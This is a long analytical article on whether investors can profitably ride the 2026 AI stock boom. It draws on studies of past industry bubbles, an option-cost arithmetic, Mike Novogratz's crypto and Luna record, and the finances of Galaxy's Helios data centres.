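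Eugene Fama had argued that a steep rise doesn't predict poor returns, and on average he was right. Two years after reaching a 100% rise, the industries that crashed had lost 42% and the others had gained 46%, so the average return was about zero. Safe government bills would have earned roughly ten percentage points more. Buying into a boom and holding on was therefore a poor investment but not usually a disaster, and doing better depended on selling at the right time.

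The industries that crashed peaked an average of six months after the 100% mark, at prices 30% higher. An investor who bought at that mark and sold at the average peak would have made 30%. Selling after a 20% fall from the peak would have left a 4% gain (1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04), and selling after a 30% fall would have left a 9% loss. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the shares lost at least 20% in a single month, so someone who checked their investments monthly could easily have missed the chance to sell after only a 20% fall.

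The time from the mark to the peak also varied widely around the six-month average. Computer hardware shares reached the mark in March 1999 and rose another 113% over 17 months, while coal shares reached it in June 2008 and started falling immediately. Nine of the 21 industries peaked within three months of reaching it.

Chip shares almost certainly met the same test by late May 2026. Their main index had gained about 40% in 2025 and another 82% since January, for a total of roughly 155% in 17 months, while the S&P 500 rose far less. Based on this record, the chance of a crash within two years was at least 50%.

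Greenwood and colleagues also compared the booms that crashed with the rest. Before a crash, prices had usually accelerated and become more volatile, younger companies had gained more than older ones, and more companies had issued new shares. The typical industry that crashed had gained 172% in two years, including 123 percentage points in the second year.

This gives a way to check Novogratz's claim that the boom wasn't spectacular enough. Chip shares were slightly lower in May 2025 than a year before, so all of their gain over the two years to May 2026 came in the second year. On this measure, the AI boom was already more abrupt by May 2026 than the average boom that crashed, and Novogratz spoke in Greenwich more than four months later.

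Sales, by contrast, were rising quickly in nearly all the American booms, including those that crashed, so Nvidia's revenue growth is little reassurance that the AI boom won't crash.

### Whole markets crash less often

The odds look better for entire stock markets. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) examined 41 national markets over more than a century and found 72 cases of a market doubling in a single year. A year later, 4% had halved and 8% had doubled again. After five years, 15% were below half their post-boom level, and about 26% had at least doubled.

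These figures look far more favourable than 53% partly because the tests differ. Goetzmann compared prices at fixed dates, so a market that fell 60% and recovered within five years wouldn't count. Greenwood and colleagues counted any large fall along the way. Those falls matter to someone who plans to sell quickly, though a long-term investor may care more about Goetzmann's measure.

Goetzmann warns that selling too early can also be expensive. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a bank in Genoa, doubled in 1602. Anyone who sold the next year would have missed a 20-year boom and waited 80 years for the price to drop back.

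*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) repeated the industry test with data from 1871 to 1938 and with modern data up to 2024. Prices after a boom were again flat on average. But the paper found that both a crash and another large rise were more likely after a boom, whereas Greenwood and colleagues had found a higher chance only of a crash. If the newer result is right, a boom is mainly a warning that prices will move a lot, up or down.

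The American market as a whole has doubled within three years too rarely to give reliable odds of what happens next. Goetzmann and colleagues counted 65 months since 1792 when the market had doubled over the previous three years, many of them from the same few booms. Within the next five years, prices doubled again after seven of those months and lost the entire gain after ten.

AI in 2026 doesn't fit neatly into either group, because AI-related companies made up nearly half of the S&P 500. The industry record seems the better guide for someone who bought chip shares in October, while an index fund falls somewhere between the two groups.

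Buying early can matter more than selling at the right time. Robert Shiller warned Alan Greenspan in December 1996 that share prices were irrationally high. The S&P 500 then roughly doubled before losing nearly half its value (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). At its low in October 2002, the index was still about 4% above its level at the time of Shiller's warning, though the Nasdaq was about 14% below its own. Someone who bought the S&P 500 when Shiller gave his warning could therefore hold it through the crash without a loss, while someone who bought at the peak in March 2000 had to sell soon afterward to avoid a large one.

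### Why informed investors stay in

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which it is sensible for investors to keep shares they know are overpriced.

In the model, a new technology makes a share's price grow faster than a safe investment. At some point the price rises above what the company is worth, but less informed buyers don't notice and keep paying more. Professional traders discover the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows how many others found out earlier. The bubble bursts once enough professionals have sold, or when it reaches its maximum size.

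Suppose ten funds discover the bubble one at a time, a month apart, and the bubble bursts once six have sold. A fund that has just found out can't tell whether it is the first or the tenth. If it is the first, the bubble will last at least another five months, even if the other funds sell as soon as they find out. It therefore has a reason to wait. The other funds reason the same way, which makes waiting safer for all of them.

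Each trader compares the gain from staying a little longer with the risk of being there for the crash. The trader should sell once

*h* > (*g* − *r*) ÷ *β*

where *h* is the chance that the bubble bursts in the next month, *g* is the monthly growth of the price while the bubble lasts, *r* is the monthly return on a safe investment, and *β* is the fraction of the price that would disappear in a crash. If the price grows by 3% a month, the safe return is 0.4% and a crash would wipe out 40%, the trader should stay until the monthly chance of a crash reaches 6.5%. If the bubble has grown so much that a crash would wipe out 60%, the limit falls to about 4.3%.

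If everybody knew the date of the crash, they would all try to sell the day before. Knowing this, they would try to sell two days before, and so on, so the bubble would never start. This doesn't happen because traders are unsure what other traders know. They sell somewhat earlier if they expect others to, but an earlier crash is smaller, so they have less to fear from staying. A bubble can continue long after every professional has recognised it, so the public talk about an AI bubble in 2026 didn't mean it was about to burst.

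The model therefore supports Novogratz's claim that someone can reasonably buy into a bubble, but it also implies a limit on how many people can profit from his advice. In the ten-fund example, at least four funds still hold their shares when the price collapses. Only investors who sell before the others get out in time, and everyone who heard the speech in Greenwich got the advice at the same time.

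A public event can also trigger a crash, even if it reveals little information, because it gives traders a common moment to sell. A fall in prices can do the same. This is probably the best argument for watching symbolic events such as the SpaceX IPO, but if everyone is watching the same event, it doesn't help any of them sell before the others.

One objection is that the model depends on a crowd of badly informed buyers. Doblas-Madrid and Lansing start from a later version in which every trader is rational. They still pay more than the expected dividends are worth, because they might be able to resell at an inflated price.

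### Investors who rode earlier bubbles

Hoare's Bank, a small London bank, is one of the best-documented examples of an investor buying into a bubble and leaving in time. In 1720 shares in the South Sea Company, a British trading company that took over much of the government's debt, rose more than sevenfold and then collapsed. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) studied the daily trades of the bank, which bought the shares despite knowing they were overpriced.

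Hoare's could have bet against the shares, and it had no outside clients pressing it to buy. It evidently bought because it expected other people's enthusiasm to last. The bank made more than £28,000 at a time when £200 a year was a comfortable income, according to Climateer Investing's *How to Ride Market Manias* (2014).

The case shows that an investor can buy into a bubble and leave in time, but not how often investors succeed. Hoare's still exists, which is partly why historians can read its records. The Sword Blade Bank, which had lent heavily against South Sea shares, stopped paying its creditors in September 1720. According to an account that Abreu and Brunnermeier cite, Isaac Newton sold with a profit of £3,500, then bought again and lost £20,000.

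*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported between 1998 and 2000, during the dot-com boom and its peak. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in expensive technology companies, compared with 21% for the market. Bets against other shares didn't cancel this out. The managers had nearly doubled their technology weighting in the third quarter of 1999, just before these shares' final surge of almost 100% in five months.

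The managers moved between technology shares instead of all leaving the sector at the peak. They often sold shares that were about to fall and bought others that were still rising. On average, hedge funds owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. Their technology shares beat similar shares by about 4.5% in the quarter after each report, although three years of data is too little to rule out luck.

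The hedge funds could move from one technology share to another because the shares peaked at different times. Of the 1,019 that peaked in 1999 or 2000, 389 peaked before the first quarter of 2000 and 345 after it. An investor in an index fund can't move between shares this way. The hedge funds also owned about 0.3% of all American shares, few enough to sell without pushing prices down much. If a tenth of all investors had tried to sell at the same time, few would have got the same prices.

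Other investors could have copied the funds to some extent. Managers have to publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that the technology shares in those reports still beat similar shares by 2.7% in the second quarter after the report date. But a fund could beat other technology shares and still lose money, for example if its shares fell 30% while the others fell 33%.

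### Professionals who got the timing wrong

Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overpriced but got the timing wrong twice. In early 1999, he acted too soon, as though the bubble was already bursting. In the third quarter, Soros's firm increased its technology holdings from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60%.

This worked until March 2000. Druckenmiller later said he had bought $6 billion of technology shares near the peak and lost $3 billion in six weeks. He resigned in April, when the fund had $8.2 billion left. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, comparing the boom to a nine-inning baseball game.

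Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares. Clients who saw other funds making more money withdrew about 25% of one of his main funds in the last quarter of 1999. He announced that he was closing it in March 2000, just as falling technology shares began to prove him right. A manager who might lose clients therefore has a stronger reason to ride a bubble than someone investing their own savings, who can trail the market for a year without clients withdrawing money.

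Price moves in 2000 also made it hard to tell when to sell. The Nasdaq fell almost 10% in the first four trading days of January, then rose 35% to its peak in March. It lost 34% in the five weeks after the peak. Between late May and mid-July it gained 35% again, which gave people a second chance to leave but also looked like a recovery. By the end of the year it was about half its March level. Someone who saw in January that selling after a 10% fall was too early, and so ignored the next such fall, would have stayed in too long in March.

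### What ordinary investors tend to do

Professionals who sell near the peak need buyers, and in the dot-com crash these were often ordinary people. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* that when prices turned in March 2000, many kinds of institutions sold technology shares while individuals, particularly customers of discount brokers, bought them faster.

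Institutions bought more of the new technology shares than individuals did as prices rose, but they seem to have been quicker to sell, as Novogratz's plan requires.

Frequent trading usually costs individuals money even without a crash. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied about 66,000 households with accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Someone who is always ready to leave a bubble will probably trade a lot and will often owe tax on the gains.

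Many people also invest most of their money after prices have risen. ARK's main fund more than doubled in price between its launch in 2014 and the end of 2023, but Morningstar estimated that its investors lost $7.1 billion over that time because they invested much of their money near the peak in early 2021. Only the fund's early buyers could sell at the wrong time and still make money.

### The odds an investor needs

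A simple example shows how reliable the boom has to be. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that AI-linked shares either gain 15% in a quarter or lose 50%. If *p* is the chance of a gain, buying breaks even when

*p* × 15% = (1 − *p*) × 50%

This gives *p* = 50 ÷ 65, or about 77%. The investor has to believe the chance of a crash in the next three months is below 23%.

If the investor also buys a put option that costs 4% of the shares' value and limits the fall to 20%, they gain 11% in a good quarter and lose 24% in a bad one. *p* then only has to be 24 ÷ 35, or about 69%.

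That is the break-even point for a single quarter. An investor who keeps all the money in from one quarter to the next needs better odds, because a 50% loss cancels a 100% gain. Making up for one crash takes five good quarters at 15%, so about 83% of quarters have to be good. With the put, it takes three good quarters at 11%, or slightly fewer. If the boom lasts one more year before the crash, $100 without puts grows to $175 and then falls to $87. With puts, it grows to $152 and falls to $115.

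The put raises the expected return only if the chance of a crash is above about 13% per quarter. At 10%, roughly what the betting odds in May implied, the expected return is 8.5% without the put and 7.5% with it. Giving up that percentage point may be well worth it as insurance against losing half the money.

Holding fewer shares also limits losses. Someone who put 54% of their money in shares and kept the rest in cash would gain about 8% in a good quarter and lose 27% in a bad one. A put that cost 6.9% would produce the same results. In this example, the put is the better choice at 4%, but buying fewer shares is better if the put costs more than 6.9%.

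### What long-dated puts cost

The price of a put depends mainly on how long it lasts and how much traders expect the share to move. Traders express this expected movement as *volatility*, an annual percentage. Nvidia's volatility has often been around 45% in calm periods and higher when investors are frightened, while the S&P 500's is usually below 25%.

The table shows what it costs to insure $100 of shares against any fall below $80. The prices come from the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method for valuing options, with an interest rate of 4.5% and no dividends.

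| Expected volatility | Three months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.10 | $1.60 | $3.10 |
| 45% | $1.50 | $6.60 | $10.60 |
| 65% | $4.00 | $12.50 | $18.80 |

Actual prices are usually somewhat higher, because many investors want protection against a crash and few want to sell it. The 4% in the example matches the price of a three-month put when investors are frightened. In a calm market the put might cost 1.5%, and the investor would need a 61% chance of a gain to break even. Insurance is therefore cheapest when nobody seems worried.

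The long-dated puts that Novogratz recommends cost less than a series of short-dated ones. At 45% volatility, a two-year put costs $10.60, while eight three-month puts in a row cost about $12. The investor also knows the price in advance. But if the shares double from $100 to $200 in the first year, a put that pays only if they fall below $80 offers little protection. To protect the new gains, the investor has to buy another put with a higher strike price.

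A put can also fail in a slow decline. Suppose a $100 share falls 15% a year for three years, and each January its owner buys a one-year put that pays if the share drops more than 20% below its price that day. The share ends at about $61, but none of the puts pays, and at $6.60 for each $100 of shares, they cost the owner about $17 in total. Most of the crashes that Greenwood and colleagues found were sudden enough for puts to help. But Roni Israelov, then at the investment firm AQR, argued in *Pathetic Protection* that puts protect investors poorly unless the fall fits the option's dates, and that owning fewer shares is usually a cheaper way to reduce risk.

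Puts that pay only in an extreme crash cost much less. In November 2025 Michael Burry said he had paid $1.84 a share for the right to sell Palantir, an AI software company, at $50 in 2027. The shares were then trading well above $150, so they had to fall by more than two thirds for the puts to pay anything at expiry. Burry spent $9.2 million, not the $912 million in news reports, which was the value of the shares the puts covered. Such a position can pay many times its cost in a collapse, but it wouldn't have covered a 50% fall.

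### Statistical tests for a bubble

Economists have also tried to detect bubbles from the pattern of prices. A common test, developed by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, searches many different periods for explosive growth. Share prices normally wander, so a rise this month does little to predict next month's change. In a bubble, the gap between price and value has to keep growing because buyers expect a profit. If a share is overpriced by $10 and the gap grows by 5% a month, the gap reaches $20 after about 14 months and $40 after about 28.

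In *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (2025), Basele, Phillips and Shi applied this approach to the Nasdaq and the seven largest American technology companies, and found signs of bubbles. This counts against the view that AI-linked shares have only followed the companies' profits. But a company whose profits are doubling can also have an explosive share price, so the result depends on how the economists estimate what the shares are worth. Nvidia's share price rose enormously up to October 2026 while its P/E stayed below its long-run median, so a test of its price could easily find a bubble where a test of its P/E would not.

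Investors can't use the test to decide when to sell, even if its result is correct. It needs some months of explosive growth before it can detect a bubble, and it identifies the bubble's end only after prices have started to fall.

### When buyers admit it is a bubble

Owen Lamont's four signs of a bubble rely less on prices. One is that people buy shares they think are overpriced, as Novogratz advises. A market full of such buyers can drop very quickly, because they have no reason to keep their shares once prices stop rising.

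In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54% said AI shares were in a bubble, yet the managers held only 3.8% of their money in cash. Some of them may have avoided AI and owned other shares, but many were probably doing what Novogratz later recommended.

Another of Lamont's signs, heavy sales of new shares, was missing in 2025, when large American companies bought back far more shares than they sold. That had begun to change by October 2026, with huge share sales by SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta. But Alphabet's sale came to only about 2% of its market value, and Greenwood and colleagues count a company as an issuer only if its number of shares grows by at least 5% in a year.

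Lamont's signs are better grounds for worrying about how a boom will end than for predicting when. The S&P 500 rose nearly 18% in the year after most fund managers in the survey called AI a bubble, and those who stayed invested made money until October 2026.

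## Novogratz's record, interests and results so far

Novogratz gave nearly the same advice about cryptocurrencies in 2017, and its results are now known. His company has since moved into AI data centres, so he has a reason to want the AI boom to continue. In the two months after his speech in Greenwich, AI-linked shares fell sharply.

### The crypto bubble of 2017

On 28 November 2017, Novogratz told a conference in New York that crypto was "going to be the biggest bubble of our lifetimes". He was starting a $500 million fund to invest in it. This was his return to managing other people's money after the investment firm Fortress closed his earlier fund in 2015 following losses. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, passed $9,900 that day, then a record. Capital Markets in Africa also reports that he said bubbles often start around ideas that are right, and that not every coin could win, even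 though it felt as if they all could.

The table shows what $1,000 of bitcoin bought at $9,900 was worth later.

| Date | Bitcoin price | Value of the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 (peak) | $19,800 | $2,000 |
| December 2018 (low) | $3,200 | $320 |
| November 2021 (peak) | $69,000 | $6,970 |
| November 2022 (low) | $15,500 | $1,570 |
| October 2025 (peak) | $126,000 | $12,730 |
| Late October 2026 | $80,150 | $8,100 |

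The return in the last row is about 26% a year, roughly twice what the S&P 500 returned before dividends. But the buyer first had to hold through a loss of two thirds, so somebody who needed the money in 2018 did very badly. Bitcoin did not rise above $9,900 for good until the autumn of 2020.

Bitcoin was also one of the best coins to buy. Ether, the second largest, has risen about fivefold since that day. Bitcoin Cash, then the third largest, cost around $1,500 and was worth less than half that eight years later. Novogratz correctly predicted that bitcoin would win as a store of value, but people who took his advice to mean crypto in general had very mixed results.

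His own position was much safer than theirs. He said he had started buying bitcoin at $90, so at $9,900 those first purchases were worth 110 times what he paid. At the low of December 2018 they would still have been worth about 35 times what he paid, while someone who bought on the day of the conference had lost 68%.

On 22 December 2017, five days after bitcoin's peak, Novogratz shelved the fund because he didn't like market conditions, and warned that bitcoin might fall to $8,000, which it did in early February. This is the best evidence that he can recognise the end of a bubble. But his advice to buy had lasted less than a month, and anyone who heard it but missed the later warning would have held on through the crash.

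His other forecasts from that period were worse. The day before the conference, he said bitcoin could easily reach $40,000 by the end of 2018, but it ended that year below $4,000. In September 2018, when bitcoin was at about $6,300, he thought the market had reached its low, but the price then halved. Galaxy, which he had built in place of the fund, lost about $273 million that year.

Leaving quickly was also harder than it looks on a long-term chart. Within about a day of Novogratz's speech, bitcoin passed $11,000 and then fell by about a fifth within hours. An investor with a rule to sell after a 20% fall would have sold at around $9,000, at a small loss, less than three weeks before the price reached $19,800.

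### Luna

Novogratz's worst recommendation was Luna, a cryptocurrency from the South Korean entrepreneur Do Kwon. Luna supported a second coin, TerraUSD, which was supposed to be worth $1. Holders could always swap one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created Luna, so if TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, swap it and make two cents. Their buying was meant to push its price back up.

This worked only while people wanted Luna. Swapping a billion TerraUSD created 12.5 million new Luna when Luna's price was $80, but a billion when it was $1. In May 2022 so many people swapped at once that the new Luna pushed its price down, and each further swap created even more. The number of Luna grew from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion within days, and both coins became almost worthless.

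Galaxy paid about $4 million for 18.5 million Luna in late 2020, a 30% discount to the market price of 31 cents. Novogratz promoted Luna, and in January 2022 he showed off a Luna tattoo on his arm. The price reached $119 that April. After Luna crashed, he wrote that the tattoo would remind him that venture investing requires humility.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that Galaxy had promoted Luna while selling its own holding without telling the public. Galaxy made hundreds of millions of dollars. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $200 million over three years to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

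The settlement doesn't show that Novogratz was insincere about Luna, since a person can believe in an investment and still take profits. But the people who listened to him needed to know that his company was selling Luna, and they didn't. For the same reason, it helps to know what Galaxy owns, owes and sells in the AI boom.

### Galaxy's data centres

Galaxy's AI business is a single campus, Helios, on a former bitcoin-mining site in Dickens County, Texas. Helios has approval to draw 1.63 gigawatts of power, and the AI cloud company CoreWeave has taken about half of that on 15-year leases. The leases should bring in more than $1.2 billion a year on average, according to The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Digital Reports $85 Million Q2 2026 Net Loss*.

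Most of this income has yet to arrive. Galaxy had handed over only the first phase by the end of June 2026, according to its 6 July press release, *Galaxy Completes Phase I Of Its Helios Data Center Campus* (Power Online). That phase supplies 133 megawatts to computing equipment, about a quarter of what CoreWeave has agreed to rent. Rent on the second phase, another 260 megawatts, should start in the second quarter of 2027.

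Galaxy made a net profit of $323 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a loss of $85 million in the second, as Hunt (2026), in *Galaxy Digital swings to $323 million quarterly profit*, reported. The data centres contributed a modest part of it. EconoTimes' *Galaxy Digital Reports $323 Million Q3 2026 Profit* (2026) breaks down the company's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items:

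| Part of Galaxy | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treasury and corporate, including gains on investments | $395 million |
| Data centres | $69 million |
| Digital assets (crypto trading, lending and fund management) | −$9 million |
| Total | $455 million |

The data centres' share was 15%. The rent they earn would be a misleadingly small share of revenue, probably less than 1%, because Galaxy counts the full price of the crypto it sells as revenue. Those sales came to tens of billions of dollars a quarter in 2025.

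Even 15% understates how much Galaxy depends on AI, because gains on investments can disappear in the next quarter, while the rent is due for 15 years. If profit rises in line with the power delivered, the data centres will earn about $270 million a quarter once CoreWeave has all its space. Novogratz had already called Helios the company's "cornerstone" in October 2025, according to The Block's *Galaxy profit jumps 1,500% in record quarter*.

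Galaxy borrowed most of the money to build Helios. It put $350 million into the first phase and arranged a three-year loan of $1.4 billion for the rest, according to Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised it. Galaxy Digital (2026) announced in July that a subsidiary was selling $3.507 billion of bonds at 9.875% interest to fund the second phase. The parent group also owes $1.3 billion on notes that lenders can exchange for Galaxy shares (Davis Polk, *Galaxy $1.3 billion exchangeable senior notes offering*). These debts come to about $6.2 billion if Galaxy draws the whole loan, which is probably more than all its shares were worth in early December.

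The 9.875% rate is expensive. The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Locks In 9.875% Rate on $3.5B AI Data Center Bond Sale* (2026) puts the interest at about $346 million a year, or 82% of the $424 million that Galaxy expects the second phase to earn in 2028 before financing costs. That leaves $78 million, but some months after the buildings are finished, Galaxy must also start repaying about $140 million of the debt a year, which would leave it $62 million short. Rising rents and a cash reserve should help cover the gap, but Galaxy has little room for delays.

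The bonds fall due in August 2031, when CoreWeave's lease will still have more than a decade to run. By then Galaxy will have repaid perhaps $500 million and will need to refinance about $3 billion. Its profit from Helios therefore depends on CoreWeave paying its rent and on lenders still being willing to finance data centres then.

Both looked less certain in the autumn. CoreWeave's bonds hit a record low of 79.5 cents on the dollar in early November, according to an EconoTimes headline. A week later CoreWeave raised its forecast for 2026 revenue, which is good for its landlord, but it also planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion and will have to borrow much of that.

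If CoreWeave stopped paying, Galaxy might survive comfortably. Only the project's own companies have promised to repay the bonds, so lenders could take the buildings but probably couldn't claim Galaxy's crypto business. Galaxy would lose its investment in the campus and most of its planned growth.

Galaxy says it could eventually develop more than 5.7 gigawatts of power. The first phase cost $1.75 billion for about 200 megawatts. At that price, the full 5.7 gigawatts would cost around $50 billion. Galaxy will probably never build all of it, but even a fifth would require more outside money than the company has raised for Helios so far.

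### How the interest could affect the advice

Novogratz benefits in several ways if investors take his advice. When they buy AI-linked shares, CoreWeave can raise money more cheaply and is more likely to pay its rent. Lenders become more willing to finance the next phase of Helios. Galaxy's shares are likely to rise too, and Novogratz is its largest shareholder. These interests can affect his judgement even if he is honest, because people who have spent years building something tend to notice the evidence in its favour.

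However, if Novogratz only wanted to promote his data centres, he would be unlikely to call AI the biggest bubble of our lifetime. Cathie Wood's view that AI will transform the economy and that shares are worth their price would serve that purpose much better. Novogratz's business also gives him information that most commentators lack, since he negotiates with the companies that rent computing space and with the lenders that finance it.

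Novogratz's interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't make those claims false. In October, Nvidia's shares were cheap relative to forecast profits, which anyone can check. It is much harder to check whether the boom was "spectacular enough" to end. That depends on Novogratz's judgement, so his interests matter more there.

Novogratz also can't follow his own advice to leave quickly. The people he was advising can sell their shares in seconds, but Galaxy has a half-built campus in Texas and leases that run into the 2040s. It is relying on AI lasting well beyond the end of any bubble, and Novogratz may well believe that it will.

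Nothing so far suggests a repeat of Luna. Novogratz's stake in AI is public, and Galaxy was buying its own shares in the autumn instead of selling them. In October it announced a $200 million buyback, enough to pay nearly seven months' interest on the new bonds. Earnings Feed's *GLXY* shows that three insiders bought $6.2 million of shares between 18 and 25 November, but it also lists a notice of a planned insider sale on 30 October.

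### Prices since the speech

The S&P 500 closed at 7,801.77 on 7 October, the day of Bloomberg's report, and AI-linked shares have since fallen much further than the index. The table measures Nvidia from its record on 6 October, the Nasdaq from its October record, and Galaxy from early November.

| | Start | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,801.77 (7 October) | about 7,370 (early December) | −5.5% |
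| Nasdaq Composite | about 27,600 (October record) | 24,187 (4 December) | about −12% |
| PHLX chip index | end of September | end of November | about −25% |
| Nvidia | $241 (6 October) | $151.72 (early December) | −37% |
| Galaxy | $15.00 (2 November) | $12.68 (1 December) | −15% |

Chip shares were probably still rising in the first days of October, so someone who bought them on 7 October had likely lost more than a quarter of their investment by the end of November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) shows that the loss was spread over both months. By 1 December, Galaxy's shares were down 71% from their 2025 record of $44.30. Its crypto business probably explains part of that fall, as bitcoin was down more than a third from its own 2025 peak.

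The worst day was 5 November, when the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% to 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The drop tested Novogratz's plan to get out quickly. An investor who planned to sell if the Nasdaq fell 10% below its record would have sold later than intended, because the index was about 7% below on the evening of 4 November and 12% below by the next evening. Selling would also have gained the investor very little. A month later the Nasdaq was only 0.5% lower still, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

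Put options, the other part of his plan, would have worked better, though the headline advice to buy left them out. At a volatility of 45%, insuring $100 of Nvidia shares for a year against any fall below $80 costs about $6.60. By early December the shares bought at the record were worth $63 and the put at least $17, so the investor would have lost at most about $27 instead of $37. At the low on 20 November the loss would have been at most $27 with the put and $48 without it.

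### The exit signals

Tiarsmith's three signals would have been little help in October and November. The first, American shares and the dollar falling together, hadn't appeared by late November, because shares had fallen but the dollar was rising.

The ten-year yield was already at a 24-year high on 7 October, so another signal, a jump in bond yields, may have appeared before anyone could act on the advice. An investor who took that as a warning would not have bought.

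The chip index has already lost a quarter of its value, but investors can't yet check whether foreigners sold Treasury bonds in October, the first month of its fall. The US Treasury won't publish those figures until mid-December.

Tiarsmith wrote on 19 October that two of the three signals had already appeared, citing American inflation of 3.7%, a 6% fall in Nvidia's shares and traders' estimate of a 42% chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise. None of these is one of the signals. A fall in one company's shares doesn't show what the dollar did, and the prospect of higher rates usually strengthens the dollar. Still, an investor who had sold that day, even for the wrong reason, would have avoided most of Nvidia's fall.

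Novogratz quickly changed his mind in December 2017, but he didn't do so this time. According to 东方财富网's report of his remarks on 27 October, nine days before the Nasdaq's worst day, he thought time would improve the credit market and did not suggest that investors should leave.

### What two months can show

The fall in AI-linked shares in the first two months counts against Novogratz. He told investors that the end was not yet near and that borrowing costs wouldn't stop the rally, but it stopped within weeks, partly because investors were worried about financing. The fall can't prove him wrong, because he gave no date or price. If the shares reach new records in 2027, he can say that October's buyers only needed to wait.

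A rough calculation shows how much weight to give this. Suppose that on 7 October there was a 10% chance that the boom was at its peak, in line with the betting odds in May. Suppose also that a fall this large follows half of all peaks but happens only a tenth of the time when a boom still has further to go. The chance that October was the peak is now

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36%

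The half and the tenth are guesses, and different guesses would give a different answer. With these numbers, the peak has become more than three times as likely, but the boom is still more likely than not to resume. Large falls happen in the middle of booms. The chip index lost well over a third of its value between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, then rose to record highs in 2026.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote on 16 November that the bubble seemed finally to have popped (Marcus, 2026, *Game over, man*). He pointed out that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since September 2025, when he called its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". He also thought that Nvidia would stop financing its customers so freely. He was right about Oracle, but Nvidia's shares rose by about a third between his September 2025 warning and their record in October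 2026. They reached their low four days after his November post and had gained 21% by early December.

Novogratz's 2017 crypto advice is a good reason not to judge too early. Bitcoin was up about 19% two months after that speech, down 57% after a year, and up more than fivefold after four years.

The 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues used to define a crash is a more useful test for the AI boom than results from the first two months. The chip index would have to drop by roughly another fifth from its level at the end of November to meet that definition.
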